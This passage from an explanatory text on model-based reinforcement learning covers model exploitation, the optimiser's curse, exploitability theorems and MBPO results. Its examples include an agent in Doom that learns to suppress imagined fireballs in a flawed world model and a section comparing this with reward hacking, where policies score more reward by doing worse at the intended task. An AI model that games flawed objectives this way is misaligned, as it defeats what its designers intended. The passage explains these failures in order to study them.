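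Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea exact. Take a set of policies and a set of functions v that assign a number to each state. Two models are *value equivalent* for these sets if

E[ r + γ v(s′) ]

is the same under both, for every state, every policy in the one set and every v in the other. This expectation is what an agent computes when it updates its values, so for those policies and functions the models are interchangeable. The dark-board model is value equivalent to the real maze for all policies and functions that ignore the lamps.

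Grimm and colleagues proved that maximising likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. If the model is too small to get everything right, likelihood training produces a compromise over all details, including irrelevant ones. They compared likelihood training with training for value equivalence on a grid of four rooms, a game of catching a falling object and a pole-balancing task, using data from random behaviour and models of limited capacity. The models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies, by the widest margin when capacity was smallest. MuZero's model, which predicts only what planning requires, roughly fits the same principle.

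The weakness is that someone has to choose the policies and functions in advance. Adding more of them leaves fewer equivalent models, and including every possible policy and function leaves only a perfect model. As the agent improves, its policy and value estimates change, so a model that was equivalent earlier may no longer be. If someone later rewards the agent for stopping whenever lamp 7 lights up, the dark-board model becomes useless.

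Lambert and colleagues tried a more modest fix, which gave training examples more weight the closer they were to an expert's trajectory. It improved results when data were scarce, but it requires an expert trajectory. Models trained only very close to that trajectory did worse, because the planner's randomness leads the agent away from it. Wei, Lambert and colleagues surveyed attempted solutions in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and still called the best way to learn a model an unresolved question. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), the mismatch is often acceptable when an agent has a single task, since the model needs to fit only what the current policy encounters, but it becomes critical once the environment changes.

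### Training a model on its own mistakes

The lamps are harmless only if the model's other predictions don't depend on them, and in Talvitie's 2014 experiments they did. His test problem, Mini-Golf, is a 20-by-3 image of black and white pixels. The agent chooses when to hit a ball, which knocks down a wall, bounces back and rolls towards a pit with a sliding cover. If the cover is in the right place, the ball gets across and the agent earns a reward of 1. The model predicts each pixel from the pixels around it in the last two images.

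In one version, Talvitie added a column of blinking lights, only one of which is on at any time. The model's memory was too short to follow their pattern, but it had enough information to predict the rest of the game perfectly. In its rollouts, several lights would come on together. The model had never seen neighbouring pixels in such surroundings during training, so its predictions for them became unreliable too, and the errors spread across the picture until it was useless for planning.

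The main version has no lights, but the model's input covers an area 7 pixels wide when it needs to cover 9. Next to the ball, this area is too small to show whether the ball is about to bounce off the wall, so the model eventually produces a stray black pixel. The error spreads in the same way. Agents that planned with this model did no better than agents that acted at random.

Talvitie's remedy, *hallucinated replay*, replaces part of the input in a training example with one of the model's own predictions and keeps the real next picture as the target. In an ordinary example, both the input and the target are real. The model still draws the stray pixel, but it learns that a lone black pixel should turn white on the next step. With this training, planning in Mini-Golf became nearly perfect, even though the model's one-step predictions were no more accurate, and in one variant much less accurate.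 The method also fixed planning in the version with blinking lights.

The method works best when the model can capture some of the environment but not all of it. When the model could in principle be perfect, ordinary training was slightly better. Very small neural networks remained useless with either method.

Randomness limits hallucinated replay more seriously. Suppose someone tosses a coin once and leaves it on the table. Half the time, even a perfect model will imagine tails where the real coin shows heads, or the reverse. Hallucinated replay then pairs the imagined tails with the real heads, which teaches the model that a coin can turn over by itself. Talvitie pointed out in 2016 that the same problem affects any method that compares a sampled rollout with what really happened. A random policy can cause this problem even in a deterministic environment if it chooses its actions separately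 in the model and in reality.

The 2016 paper therefore assumes a deterministic environment and a rollout policy whose actions don't depend on the state, and it runs the same actions in the model and the environment. Under these conditions, Talvitie proved that a model's error on its own outputs gives a tighter bound on the value error than its ordinary one-step error. He tested this in Shooter, a game in which a spaceship fires at targets with moving bullseyes. The model couldn't predict the bullseyes but could predict everything else. With ordinary training, the errors made whole targets vanish from the rollouts after a few steps. Self-correcting training produced a good policy where the other methods failed.

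The guarantee, however, requires a separate model for each step of the rollout. Talvitie tested a single model for all steps on a version of the game with fixed bullseyes, where a perfect model was available. Performance improved at first and then collapsed as the training rollouts grew longer. Once a rollout has lost a target, the training example shows a picture without the target followed by one with it. The model learns that targets appear without a cause, which makes its next rollouts worse. Shorter training rollouts reduced the problem, but there was no principled way to choose their length.

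### Predicting several steps at once

Another approach is to judge the model by its error several steps ahead. This is closer to what the return depends on, because a model that is wrong at step 3 but right again by step 4 is penalised only for step 3. Talvitie notes that this error is difficult to minimise directly, and in a random environment, comparing sampled rollouts has the same problem as in the coin example.

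A model can also predict the state many steps ahead directly, without predicting the states in between. *When to Trust Your Model*, the paper that introduced MBPO, lists this beside training on the model's own outputs as a way to deal with compounding error, though MBPO itself relies on ensembles and short rollouts. Because the model's predictions aren't fed back into it, errors can't compound, but it has to learn the effects of whole sequences of actions. From any cell of the maze there are 4 single moves and 1,048,576 sequences of ten. A model that jumps ten steps ahead can test a fixed list of moves, but it can't train a policy that reacts to what it sees, because that policy needs the states in between. For example, an agent that turns left when it sees a barrier can't choose its fifth move until it knows where the fourth one took it.

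## Model exploitation

The errors described so far would arise even if the policy were chosen at random. An agent instead searches for the policy that scores highest in its model, and a policy can score highly because it is good or because errors in the model inflate its score. The more policies the agent tries, the more it finds with inflated scores.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 policies that are all equally good, and the model's score for each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the agent picked a policy at random, the score would be right on average. If it picks the policy with the highest score, it gets the one with the largest error, which on average looks about 3.2 better than it is. The average overestimate is about 1.5 with ten policies, 2.5 with 100 and 4.9 with a million.

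*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name. The paper is about decision analysis, in which an analyst estimates the value of each option and recommends the one with the highest estimate. With three equally good options and errors of the same size as above, the true value of the recommended option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. This gap shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart, a finding that still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a mistake in their simulation. An option that is far better than the rest is recommended whatever its error, so we can infer little about the error from the recommendation.

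Policies that an agent scores in a single world model share many transitions, and therefore many errors. If three quarters of the variance in the errors is common to all 1,000 policies, the top-scoring policy's score is only 1.6 too high.

In this example the agent ends up with a false score but loses nothing, since any other policy would have done equally well. It does lose something if the policies differ in true value and the model's scores are less accurate for some of them. Suppose the true values of the 1,000 policies have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Of these policies, 900 keep to states that the data cover well, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 100 reach states that the data barely cover, and their errors have a standard deviation of 3. The highest score among the 900 is then about 3.6, for a policy with a true value of about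 2.9. The highest score among the 100 is about 7.9, for a policy with a true value of only about 0.8, and the agent almost always picks that policy.

*Model exploitation* occurs when optimisation favours a policy because the model is wrong about it. This can happen without the agent detecting the error or intending to use it, because the agent ranks policies by score and the highest scores will come from the places where the model is least reliable.

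Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". These methods shrink each estimate towards the average, and shrink it more if its error is likely to be large. In the example one would multiply the score of 3.6 by 0.8 and the score of 7.9 by 0.1, which reverses the choice. But this requires knowing how large the errors are for each group of policies, and a model that is wrong about a place may be equally wrong about its own accuracy there. (Ensembles are one attempt to estimate it.)

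### How the term developed

Control engineers encountered model exploitation long before it had that name. Schneider (1996), in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, considered a factory that runs a production line conservatively, so its records cover only a small part of what the line could do. His test case was a simulated cart with a pole balanced on top, which had to reach a target position quickly without dropping the pole. He fitted a model to 50 data points from a simple controller that kept the cart near the target, then computed the best policy as if the model were correct.

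That policy worked when the cart started 12 units from the target, but from further out it dropped the pole. The best path in the model had strayed to pole angles and speeds far from any in the data. A second version, which took the model's uncertainty into account, handled the pole much more gently. It covered 17 units without dropping it and got faster over the next two attempts. (The "exploiting" in Schneider's title refers to this use of uncertainty estimates, not to an agent that takes advantage of a faulty model.)

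Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) called the problem *model bias* and credited Schneider, among others, with pointing it out. They meant the built-in assumption that the learned model resembles the environment closely enough. Many different functions can fit a small set of observations. A method that uses only one of them will make essentially arbitrary predictions away from the data, with full confidence. PILCO, their method for learning robot control, therefore plans with a distribution over plausible functions.

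"Model bias" describes a fault in the model, while "model exploitation" also refers to the optimiser that turns the fault into behaviour. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) traces the change in vocabulary to about 2018, when researchers training neural networks began to describe policies as exploiting the regions where a model is uncertain. "Model exploitation" became a set phrase after Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* and the 2019 MBPO paper.

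### Fireballs that never form

Ha and Schmidhuber observed exploitation in a scenario from the video game Doom. The agent has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters at the far end of a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 attempts exceeds 750.

The system had three parts. One network compressed each picture into 64 numbers. A second network, which kept a memory of what had happened so far, predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. The third part, the controller, chose each move from the current 64 numbers and that memory. It was deliberately small, with 1,088 parameters. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the first two parts on 10,000 recorded episodes of random play. They then trained the controller entirely in the imagined game, using an evolutionary algorithm, which tries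 many variants and builds on the ones that survive longest.

In early experiments, the agent learned to stop the imagined monsters' fireballs by moving in certain ways, which is impossible in Doom. In some rollouts, its movements kept the monsters from firing at all. If a fireball did begin to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving.

Ha and Schmidhuber say such tricks were easier to find because their controller could read the predicting network's memory. This is like having access to the internal state of the game engine, whereas a human player sees only the screen. The search could therefore find movements that pushed the memory into a state from which no fireballs follow. Ha and Schmidhuber also note that such a policy usually works by visiting states far from the training data.

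Their remedy was to make the imagined game more random. The predicting network outputs a mixture of several probability distributions, and different parts of the mixture can stand for different events, such as a monster firing or holding fire. A setting called the *temperature* controls how much randomness goes into drawing the next state from this mixture. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it in the real game:

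| Temperature | Score in the imagined game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agent survived almost to the end of the imagined game but did no better than random play in the real one. The result at 0.10 isn't a clean case of an agent learning to exploit a flaw, because with so little randomness the model never switched to the part of its mixture in which fireballs form. The monsters failed to shoot whatever the agent did, so nearly any policy would have scored close to 2,100 and the agent had nothing to learn from. The agent's tricks for making fireballs vanish are better evidence of exploitation,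 although Ha and Schmidhuber describe them without reporting how often they occurred.

Added randomness brought the fireballs back, so the agent had to practise dodging. It also made tricks less reliable, because a movement that suppresses a fireball by putting the memory into an exact state may fail when chance disturbs that state. At a temperature of 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, and the agent scored higher in Doom than it had in training.

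Raising the temperature made the imagined game less realistic. Fireballs took less predictable paths, and the agent sometimes died without any visible cause. At a temperature of 1.30, the agent's score in the real game fell to 753, though it also varied much less, which suggests more cautious play. Ha and Schmidhuber found that too much randomness makes the imagined game too hard to learn from. They treat the temperature as a setting to tune. Imagined scores can't be used to tune it, since they were highest where the real scores were lowest, so the agents have to be tested in the real game. Running a hundred attempts at each of five temperatures is easy in Doom but might not be for a car on a road.

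### Reversed rankings

A better model of Doom might have contained no such tricks. Bhamidipaty and colleagues ask whether any imperfect model can be safe in this sense, and they begin with a definition. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π in the environment and Ĵ(π) its expected return in the model. The model is *exploitable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

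J(π) > J(π′)  and  Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

The definition depends only on the order of the scores, not their accuracy. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call a model *equivalent* to the environment if both rank all policies in the same order. The model that makes every route in the maze look two moves shorter is an example. They call a model *trivial* if it gives all policies the same return, so it can't reverse the order of any two policies either.

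Ordinary model errors can reverse the ranking of two routes. In the icy cell, the agent really slides 20% of the time, but the model predicts 30%. Suppose the cell lies on the 14-move route, a slide adds ten moves, and a dry route takes 16 moves. With γ = 0.95, the icy route is really worth 0.472 and the dry one 0.463. In the model, the icy route is worth only 0.452, so the agent takes the dry one and loses a small amount of value.

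The paper's main theorem shows that this is the normal case. Every model that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the environment is exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open subset. A policy that may choose at random assigns a probability to each action in each state. The maze has about 50 open cells, and three numbers per cell fix the probabilities of its four actions, so about 150 numbers describe a policy. A set of policies contains an open subset if it includes some policy whose numbers can all be changed slightly, in any combination, without leaving the set.

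The proof compares how the two returns respond to small changes. Suppose that, at some policy, raising one of the 150 numbers, x, raises the return in the environment at a rate of 3, and raising another, y, raises it at a rate of 1. In the model the rates are the other way round. Now lower x by 0.01 and raise y by 0.02:

environment: 3 × (−0.01) + 1 × 0.02 = −0.01

model: 1 × (−0.01) + 3 × 0.02 = +0.05

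The *gradient* of a policy's return lists the rates at which the return changes with each policy parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. If the gradients for the environment and the model differ in direction at all, some small change to the policy raises its return in the model and lowers its return in the environment. The old and new policies then form a reversed pair.

A model could avoid exploitation only if the two gradients pointed the same way throughout the open subset. The solution to V = R + γPV, the equation for a policy's value, is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. A polynomial that is zero along a stretch of a line is zero along the whole line. For the same reason, gradients that align throughout a small region must align for all policies that give every action a nonzero probability. Any two of these policies with equal returns in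 the environment are connected by a path along which that return stays constant. Because the gradients align, the model's return also stays constant along the path, and whenever one return rises, so does the other. The model therefore ranks all policies correctly, which makes it equivalent, and the theorem excludes equivalent models.

Reversals can also occur among policies that a competent agent would consider. The theorem applies to the set of all policies within some small distance of the best return and to the set of all nearly deterministic policies, because each set contains an open subset.

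### The comparison with reward hacking

A reward function can also be an imperfect stand-in for what people want. *Reward hacking* occurs when an agent earns more of the stated reward by doing worse at the intended task. Bhamidipaty and colleagues took the form of their definition from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022). *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, the 2022 paper, defines a pair of reward functions as hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders.

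Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot. Its owner values a clean attic, a clean bedroom and a clean kitchen equally. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, the robot scores 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. If the reward counts both the attic and the bedroom, no set of clean rooms earns a higher reward than a set the owner prefers.

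This second reward is safe only while the robot makes definite choices. If the robot can also act at random, it could clean the kitchen for certain and the attic nine times in ten. That policy earns a stated reward of 0.9 and is worth 1.9 to the owner. Cleaning only the attic earns a stated reward of 1, so the stated reward ranks it higher even though the owner prefers the other policy. Such reversals appear among the random policies that lie between the definite ones. Skalse and colleagues proved that on any set of policies with an open subset, two non-trivial reward functions either agree on the whole ranking or reverse some pair.

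Their proof relies on linearity, so it doesn't extend to world models. A policy's return is linear in the rewards because it is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy collects it. But the return isn't linear in the transition probabilities, because changing where one step leads also changes where every later step begins. The gradient argument doesn't require linearity, so it covers both cases.

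For a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues had better news. On nearly any such list there is an imperfect reward function that reverses nothing and is not trivial. To find one, turn the true reward gradually into its opposite. Before any two policies can change places they must tie, and at the first tie the ranking has lost a distinction but contains no reversal. (Bhamidipaty and colleagues noticed that the proof needs one more condition, which excludes lists whose policies differ in only one respect.)

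No such guarantee holds for world models. The counterexample has two states, A and B, and two actions. The agent starts in either state with equal chance and earns 1 for taking the first action in A or the second action in B. The list contains three policies: one always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and one always takes the first action, so it earns rewards only in A. Wherever the actions lead, the first policy ranks highest, the second lowest, and the third in between. Every possible model therefore ranks the list correctly, so there is no imperfect ranking, with or without a reversal.

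The guarantee's failure is harmless here because no model can mislead anyone about these three policies. The example shows that the result for rewards doesn't extend to transitions, but it doesn't settle which lists of policies allow a wrong model to be safe. A finite list can also be very large. The maze has about 4⁵⁰ deterministic policies, or roughly 10³⁰. A developer with a shortlist of three can try them all in the environment.

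If a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward function reverses the same ranking in the real environment. It does so by rewarding each action in each state according to how much more often the worse policy takes it than the better one does. The converse is false. Suppose an agent earns 1 for pressing the left button in any state. A reward function that mistakenly rewards the right button instead reverses the best and worst policies. A mistaken transition model can't, because it can be wrong only about where the buttons lead, and the reward doesn't depend on that.

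The reduction has limited practical use, because writing the reward requires already knowing the reversed pair. It doesn't turn a method for preventing reward hacking into one for preventing model exploitation. The remedies differ as well. An agent can correct its model by trying an action in the environment and recording where it leads, but the environment doesn't supply the reward that people should have written.

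### Whether training finds a reversal

The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists but doesn't settle whether training would ever move from the better policy to the worse one. In the example with x and y, an agent that follows the model's gradient raises y three times as fast as x. Each small step in that direction also improves the return in the environment, at a rate of 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6. The step that hurt the agent went in a direction that gradient ascent wouldn't have taken at that point.

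Small steps up the model's gradient improve the policy in the environment as long as that gradient is less than 90 degrees from the environment's own. This condition is easier to meet early in training, when almost any sensible change is an improvement under both. Later, the policy may have made most of the real gains, and those that remain in the model are more likely to be false. Skalse and colleagues describe the same pattern for rewards. In several published experiments, the stated and true rewards rose together at first, and then the true reward collapsed while the stated one kept rising.

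They argue that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which optimising deliberately flawed rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings. They also note that the definition treats both directions alike, although some reversals are very unlikely to matter. A robot that learns to wash dishes could in theory do more good by solving climate change, but training it to clean dishes won't lead it to do that.

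Nobody has comparable odds for world models in general, and the odds would depend on the search method as well as the model. The evolutionary search in the Doom experiment could jump between quite different controllers instead of only following the gradient, and it found a way to make the fireballs vanish.

### How large a reversal matters

Even a reversal that training finds may be trivial, like the one on the icy route, which leaves the agent only 0.009 worse off. A theorem that counts such cases will rule out nearly every model, including clearly useful ones.

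One response is to compare the agent with a fixed standard. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a flawed reward is hackable only if it correlates with the true reward to begin with and the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than some reference policy. If we apply the same comparison to the Doom agents, with random play as the reference, the agents trained at temperatures of 0.10 and 0.50 do worse than random play, though the difference could be due to chance. The other three do much better than random play.

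Bhamidipaty and colleagues instead set a threshold for the size of the reversal. A model is *ε-exploitable* if some policy π beats π′ by more than ε in the environment while π′ beats π by more than ε in the model. This leads to a positive result. By the tight form of the simulation lemma, the return of any policy differs between model and environment by at most an amount D, which depends on γ and on the largest one-step error δ. A reversal larger than ε on both sides requires two such differences that add up to more than 2ε, so it can't happen if D is no larger than ε. Solving for the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) gives the *safe horizon*:

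H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

If the effective horizon is no longer than H, no reversal can exceed ε. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the model may misplace 1% of the probability at each step and still never reverse a pair by more than one step's full reward, provided that the effective horizon is at most 11 steps. Other values come out like this:

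| Largest one-step error δ | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 11 | 37 |
| 0.001 | 11 | 33 | 106 |

A tenfold improvement in the model lengthens the safe horizon only about threefold. Bhamidipaty and colleagues offer √(ε/δ) as a conservative rule of thumb, which gives 10 instead of 11 for the worked example.

Whether ε is small depends on the task. For a robot that earns up to 1 at every step, losing 1 in total may not matter. The agent in the maze receives a single reward, and its best possible return is 0.51, so a guarantee with ε = 1 allows any mistake. With ε = 0.1, about a fifth of the best return, and a model error of 1%, the safe horizon is less than 4 moves, while the goal is 14 moves away. To cover the maze's effective horizon of 20, the model's largest error could be at most about 1 in 3,800.

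Bhamidipaty and colleagues found a case that reaches the limit, so no formula based only on ε and δ can guarantee a longer horizon. The case resembles the room with the trapdoor, except that the agent can choose between a safe action and one that risks the fall, and the model swaps the two.

Typical cases can be much milder. The researchers searched through random models of a three-state environment at γ = 0.9, using policies that choose between two actions with probabilities that don't depend on the state. In one exploitable model, the largest error was 0.81 and the largest reversal was 0.66, far below the theoretical limit of 8.79. Another had a smaller maximum error, 0.64, but its largest reversal was 4.35. The largest error is therefore a poor guide to how much damage a particular model can do.

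Developers also can't determine it directly from a dataset, so the safe horizon is more useful for understanding how error and horizon trade off than for certifying a model. Both the theorem and the formula assume finitely many states and actions, so neither covers a robot arm whose joint angles vary continuously. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave the continuous case to future work.

### Planning less far ahead

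The safe horizon is consistent with a practical observation from a decade earlier. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) found that an agent with a poor model can do better if it plans as though the distant future mattered less than it does. They separated two discount factors that people usually treat as one. The task's discount factor determines how good a policy really is, while the planner's is a setting that can be lowered freely.

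One experiment used 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions, and estimated a model of each from between 2 and 20 samples of every state-action pair. The task's discount factor was 0.99. As the planner's discount factor increased towards 0.99, the chosen policy performed better and better in the model, but its return in the environment rose at first and then fell. The planner's discount factor that gave the highest return in the environment was below 0.99 and increased with the amount of data.

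Machine learning researchers call this pattern *overfitting*, in which a flexible method fits the noise in a small sample as well as the real regularities. Jiang and colleagues showed that the planner's discount factor controls how flexible the planner is. They fixed the rewards and counted the policies that could be best under some set of transition probabilities. If the factor is 0, only immediate rewards matter, so normally just one policy can be best. The set of policies that could be best never shrinks as the factor rises, and close to 1 it contains at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies in an environment of this size. A short-sighted planner therefore chooses among fewer policies, which weakens the optimiser's curse.

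Jiang and colleagues also proved a bound on the loss, which has two parts. The first comes from short-sightedness and shrinks as the planner looks further ahead. The second comes from errors in the model, and it grows with the planning horizon and shrinks with more data. The bound explains why an intermediate discount factor tends to be best, but it is too loose to determine which one. For example, if the planner uses a discount factor of 0.9 for a task with a discount factor of 0.99, the short-sightedness part alone allows a loss of 90 out of a possible 100.

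The safe horizon does not account for that part of the loss, because it applies the same discount factor to the model and the environment. An agent that shortens its horizon to 11 steps to stay within the guarantee gets a reliable ranking by short-term return, but its users may care about the longer term. Suppose the maze has a side exit two moves from the start that gives a reward of 0.35 and ends the episode. With the task's γ of 0.95, the goal is worth more than the exit (0.51 versus 0.33). An effective horizon of 11 reduces the goal's value to 0.29 and the exit's only to 0.32, so the agent leaves by the side exit even if its model is perfect.

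## Short imagined rollouts from real states

An agent can limit the damage from a faulty model by stopping each imagined rollout after a few steps and using its value estimate in place of all later rewards. It can keep the task's discount factor, so it still takes distant rewards into account. In the maze with the side exit, an agent that imagines only two moves at a time can still prefer the distant goal if its value estimates already reflect the route there. The agent starts these short rollouts from states recorded in the environment so that it can practise every part of the task.

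Running short imagined rollouts from real states is probably the most common compromise between real and imagined experience. The best-known version is MBPO (model-based policy optimisation), which Janner, Fu and colleagues introduced in *When to Trust Your Model* in 2019.

### MBPO line by line

MBPO builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from replay without a world model. SAC trains a *critic*, a network that estimates Q(s, a), and an *actor*, which is the policy. The actor shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly while keeping some randomness. MBPO leaves this learner alone and changes the data it trains on:

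1. Start with an untrained policy, an untrained model and two empty stores, one for real transitions and one for imagined ones.
2. Fit the model to all the real data so far. The model is an ensemble of seven neural networks. Each predicts the next state and the reward as normal distributions, with a mean and a variance for every quantity.
3. Take one step in the environment with the current policy and store the transition.
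4. Pick a recorded state at random and run the current policy from there for n steps in the model, using a randomly chosen network at each step. Store the imagined transitions. Do this 400 times.
5. Update the actor and critic 20 to 40 times on imagined transitions.
6. Go back to step 3. After every 1,000 real steps, go back to step 2 instead and refit the model.

With a rollout length of n = 1, this is essentially Dyna with neural networks. Longer rollouts take the current policy further from the recorded states, which were reached by earlier policies, but they also give model errors more steps over which to compound.

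### Why the bound favours no model at all

Janner and colleagues began by analysing full-length rollouts. Let ε_m be the model's average one-step error, in total variation distance, over the states that the data-collecting policy visits. Let ε_π be the largest distance, in any state, between the action probabilities of that policy and those of the new one. If no reward is larger than r_max in size, the new policy's return in the environment is at least its return in the model minus

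C = 2γ r_max (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ)² + 4 r_max ε_π / (1 − γ)

If the new policy's return in the model exceeds the old policy's real return by more than C, the new policy is certain to be an improvement. Unlike the worst-case error in the simulation lemma, ε_m is an average over familiar states, so developers can estimate it from held-out data. The tradeoff is that C also grows as the new policy moves further from the old one.

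With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1, a model error of 0.01 and no policy change, C = 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 198, although the largest possible return is 100. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can exceed that margin. C is twice the 99 that the simulation lemma gave for the same numbers because the proof allows for negative rewards. With a perfect model and a policy change of 0.01, C is 400.

Short rollouts that branch off recorded states have their own bound. After collecting terms, the penalty for rollouts of n steps is

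2 r_max [ γⁿ ε_π / (1 − γ)² + 2ε_π / (1 − γ) + n (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ) ]

The first term arises because the rollouts start from states the old policy visited, and it shrinks as the rollouts get longer. The last term comes from the model's errors and grows with every step. One more step lowers the first term by at most ε_π/(1 − γ) and raises the last by at least twice that amount. The penalty is therefore always smallest at n = 0, which means not using the model. With both errors at 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the penalty is 204 for n = 0, 208 for n = 1 and 245 for n = 10.

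The 2ε_π in the last term causes this. The proof assumes nothing about how well the model generalises, so it treats any change of policy as additional model error. Janner and colleagues measured how much error such a change really adds. They trained a model on data from one policy, went on improving the policy without retraining the model, and checked the model against each later policy. Its error grew as the policies moved away from the first one, but the growth was slower when the model had more training data. Writing ε′ for the model's error under the new policy, estimated from this trend, the penalty becomes

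2 r_max [ γⁿ ε_π / (1 − γ)² + n ε′ / (1 − γ) ]

A first imagined step now helps whenever the model's error under the new policy, ε′, is smaller than the policy change, ε_π. For example, with γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.02 and ε′ = 0.01, the best rollout length is 69 steps.

The argument for using a model is weaker than it looks. At 69 steps the penalty is 338, compared with 400 without the model, and both are far above the largest return. Estimating ε′ also requires real data from the newer policies. Janner and colleagues used the result to motivate short rollouts and set the length separately for each task.

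### Results on the original tasks

In tests on simulated robots from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of reinforcement learning tasks, MBPO performed as well on the four-legged Ant after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. It learned to control the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d in the equivalent of 14 and 40 minutes of real time. Its final performance was comparable to that of the best methods without a model.

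MBPO also makes many more updates per real step than SAC normally does, and van Hasselt and colleagues had found that extra updates on replayed data could account for much of a model's apparent advantage. Janner and colleagues therefore ran SAC on Hopper with similarly many updates and no imagined data. It learned slightly faster than usual but still fell far short of MBPO, so the model did help on this task.

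Rollout length mattered less than one might expect. The best schedule on Hopper increased the length n from 1 to 15 steps during training, but a constant n = 1 kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse results even though the researchers considered the model accurate enough for them, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. Most of the gain thus came from predicting the result of one action by the current policy in a state that the agent had really visited.

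Janner and colleagues also looked for model exploitation. They ran a trained Hopper policy in both the model and the environment, and the returns were highly correlated. Across all the tasks, returns tended to be lower in the model than in the environment, the opposite of what the optimiser's curse would produce. This is good evidence against severe exploitation on these robots, though checking already trained policies can't rule out reversals elsewhere.

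### The same algorithm on other robots

For several years researchers built on MBPO and mostly tested their versions on Gym. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) tested MBPO on the DeepMind Control Suite, which simulates robots broadly similar to Gym's with the same physics engine. They rewrote MBPO to use one-step rollouts and run about 40 times faster. On six Gym tasks, their version learned as efficiently as the original, which uses longer rollouts, and consistently beat SAC.

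Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then ran MBPO with the same settings on 15 of the harder Control Suite tasks. On six of them, MBPO never improved on its initial random policy, while SAC, the same learner without imagined data, started improving immediately. On the others, MBPO ranged from learning more slowly than SAC to matching it. A second algorithm, ALM, which trains its policy on a learned compressed description of the state, also failed on six tasks, but performed well once they removed the imagined data.

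To compare model errors across tasks, they divided the size of the error by the size of the correct answer:

‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ × 100%

Here y is the real next state and reward, and ŷ is the prediction. On the six Gym tasks, the error settled well below 25%. On the six failed Control Suite tasks, it settled above 25%, and for the hopping robot it settled above 100%, which is the error of a model that always predicts zero. These are single-step errors on the model's own training data, so neither distribution shift nor compounding error can explain them.

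Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also varied the share of imagined data in each training batch, which is normally 95%. On two tasks, making a hopping robot and a humanoid stand, a larger share led to lower returns. For the humanoid, even a small share severely reduced returns.

The remedies they tried mostly failed:

| Change to MBPO | Result on the Control Suite |
|---|---|
| 174 combinations of settings, in 441 runs on the two standing tasks | No consistent improvement |
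| Layer normalisation, which keeps the critic's outputs within bounds | Less extreme value estimates, but no consistent advantage over SAC |
| Periodically resetting the model's parameters | No noticeable change |
| Periodically resetting the actor and critic | Beat ordinary SAC on two four-legged tasks, but SAC with the same resets did better on most tasks |
| Replacing the learned model with the simulator itself | Learned where it had failed before, but did not beat SAC consistently |

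In the last test, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil modified the simulator to start from any recorded state, which gave MBPO a model without errors. On four of the six tasks, MBPO still learned no more efficiently than SAC. Some of MBPO's difficulty must therefore come from how the learner uses imagined data, or from the tasks themselves.

The two collections differ in ways that could matter. For example, Gym ends an episode when certain robots fall over, and the Control Suite doesn't. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil report that MBPO failed when Voelcker and colleagues removed this rule from Gym's hopper. But MBPO did fairly well on the walking robot in both collections, so the rule can't be the whole explanation.

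### Two faults in what the model predicts

The 2025 paper called the gap "fundamental". In a follow-up, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, traced most of it to two ordinary design choices and repaired them. They call the repair Fixing That Free Lunch. (The follow-up counts seven failed tasks where the first paper counted six.)

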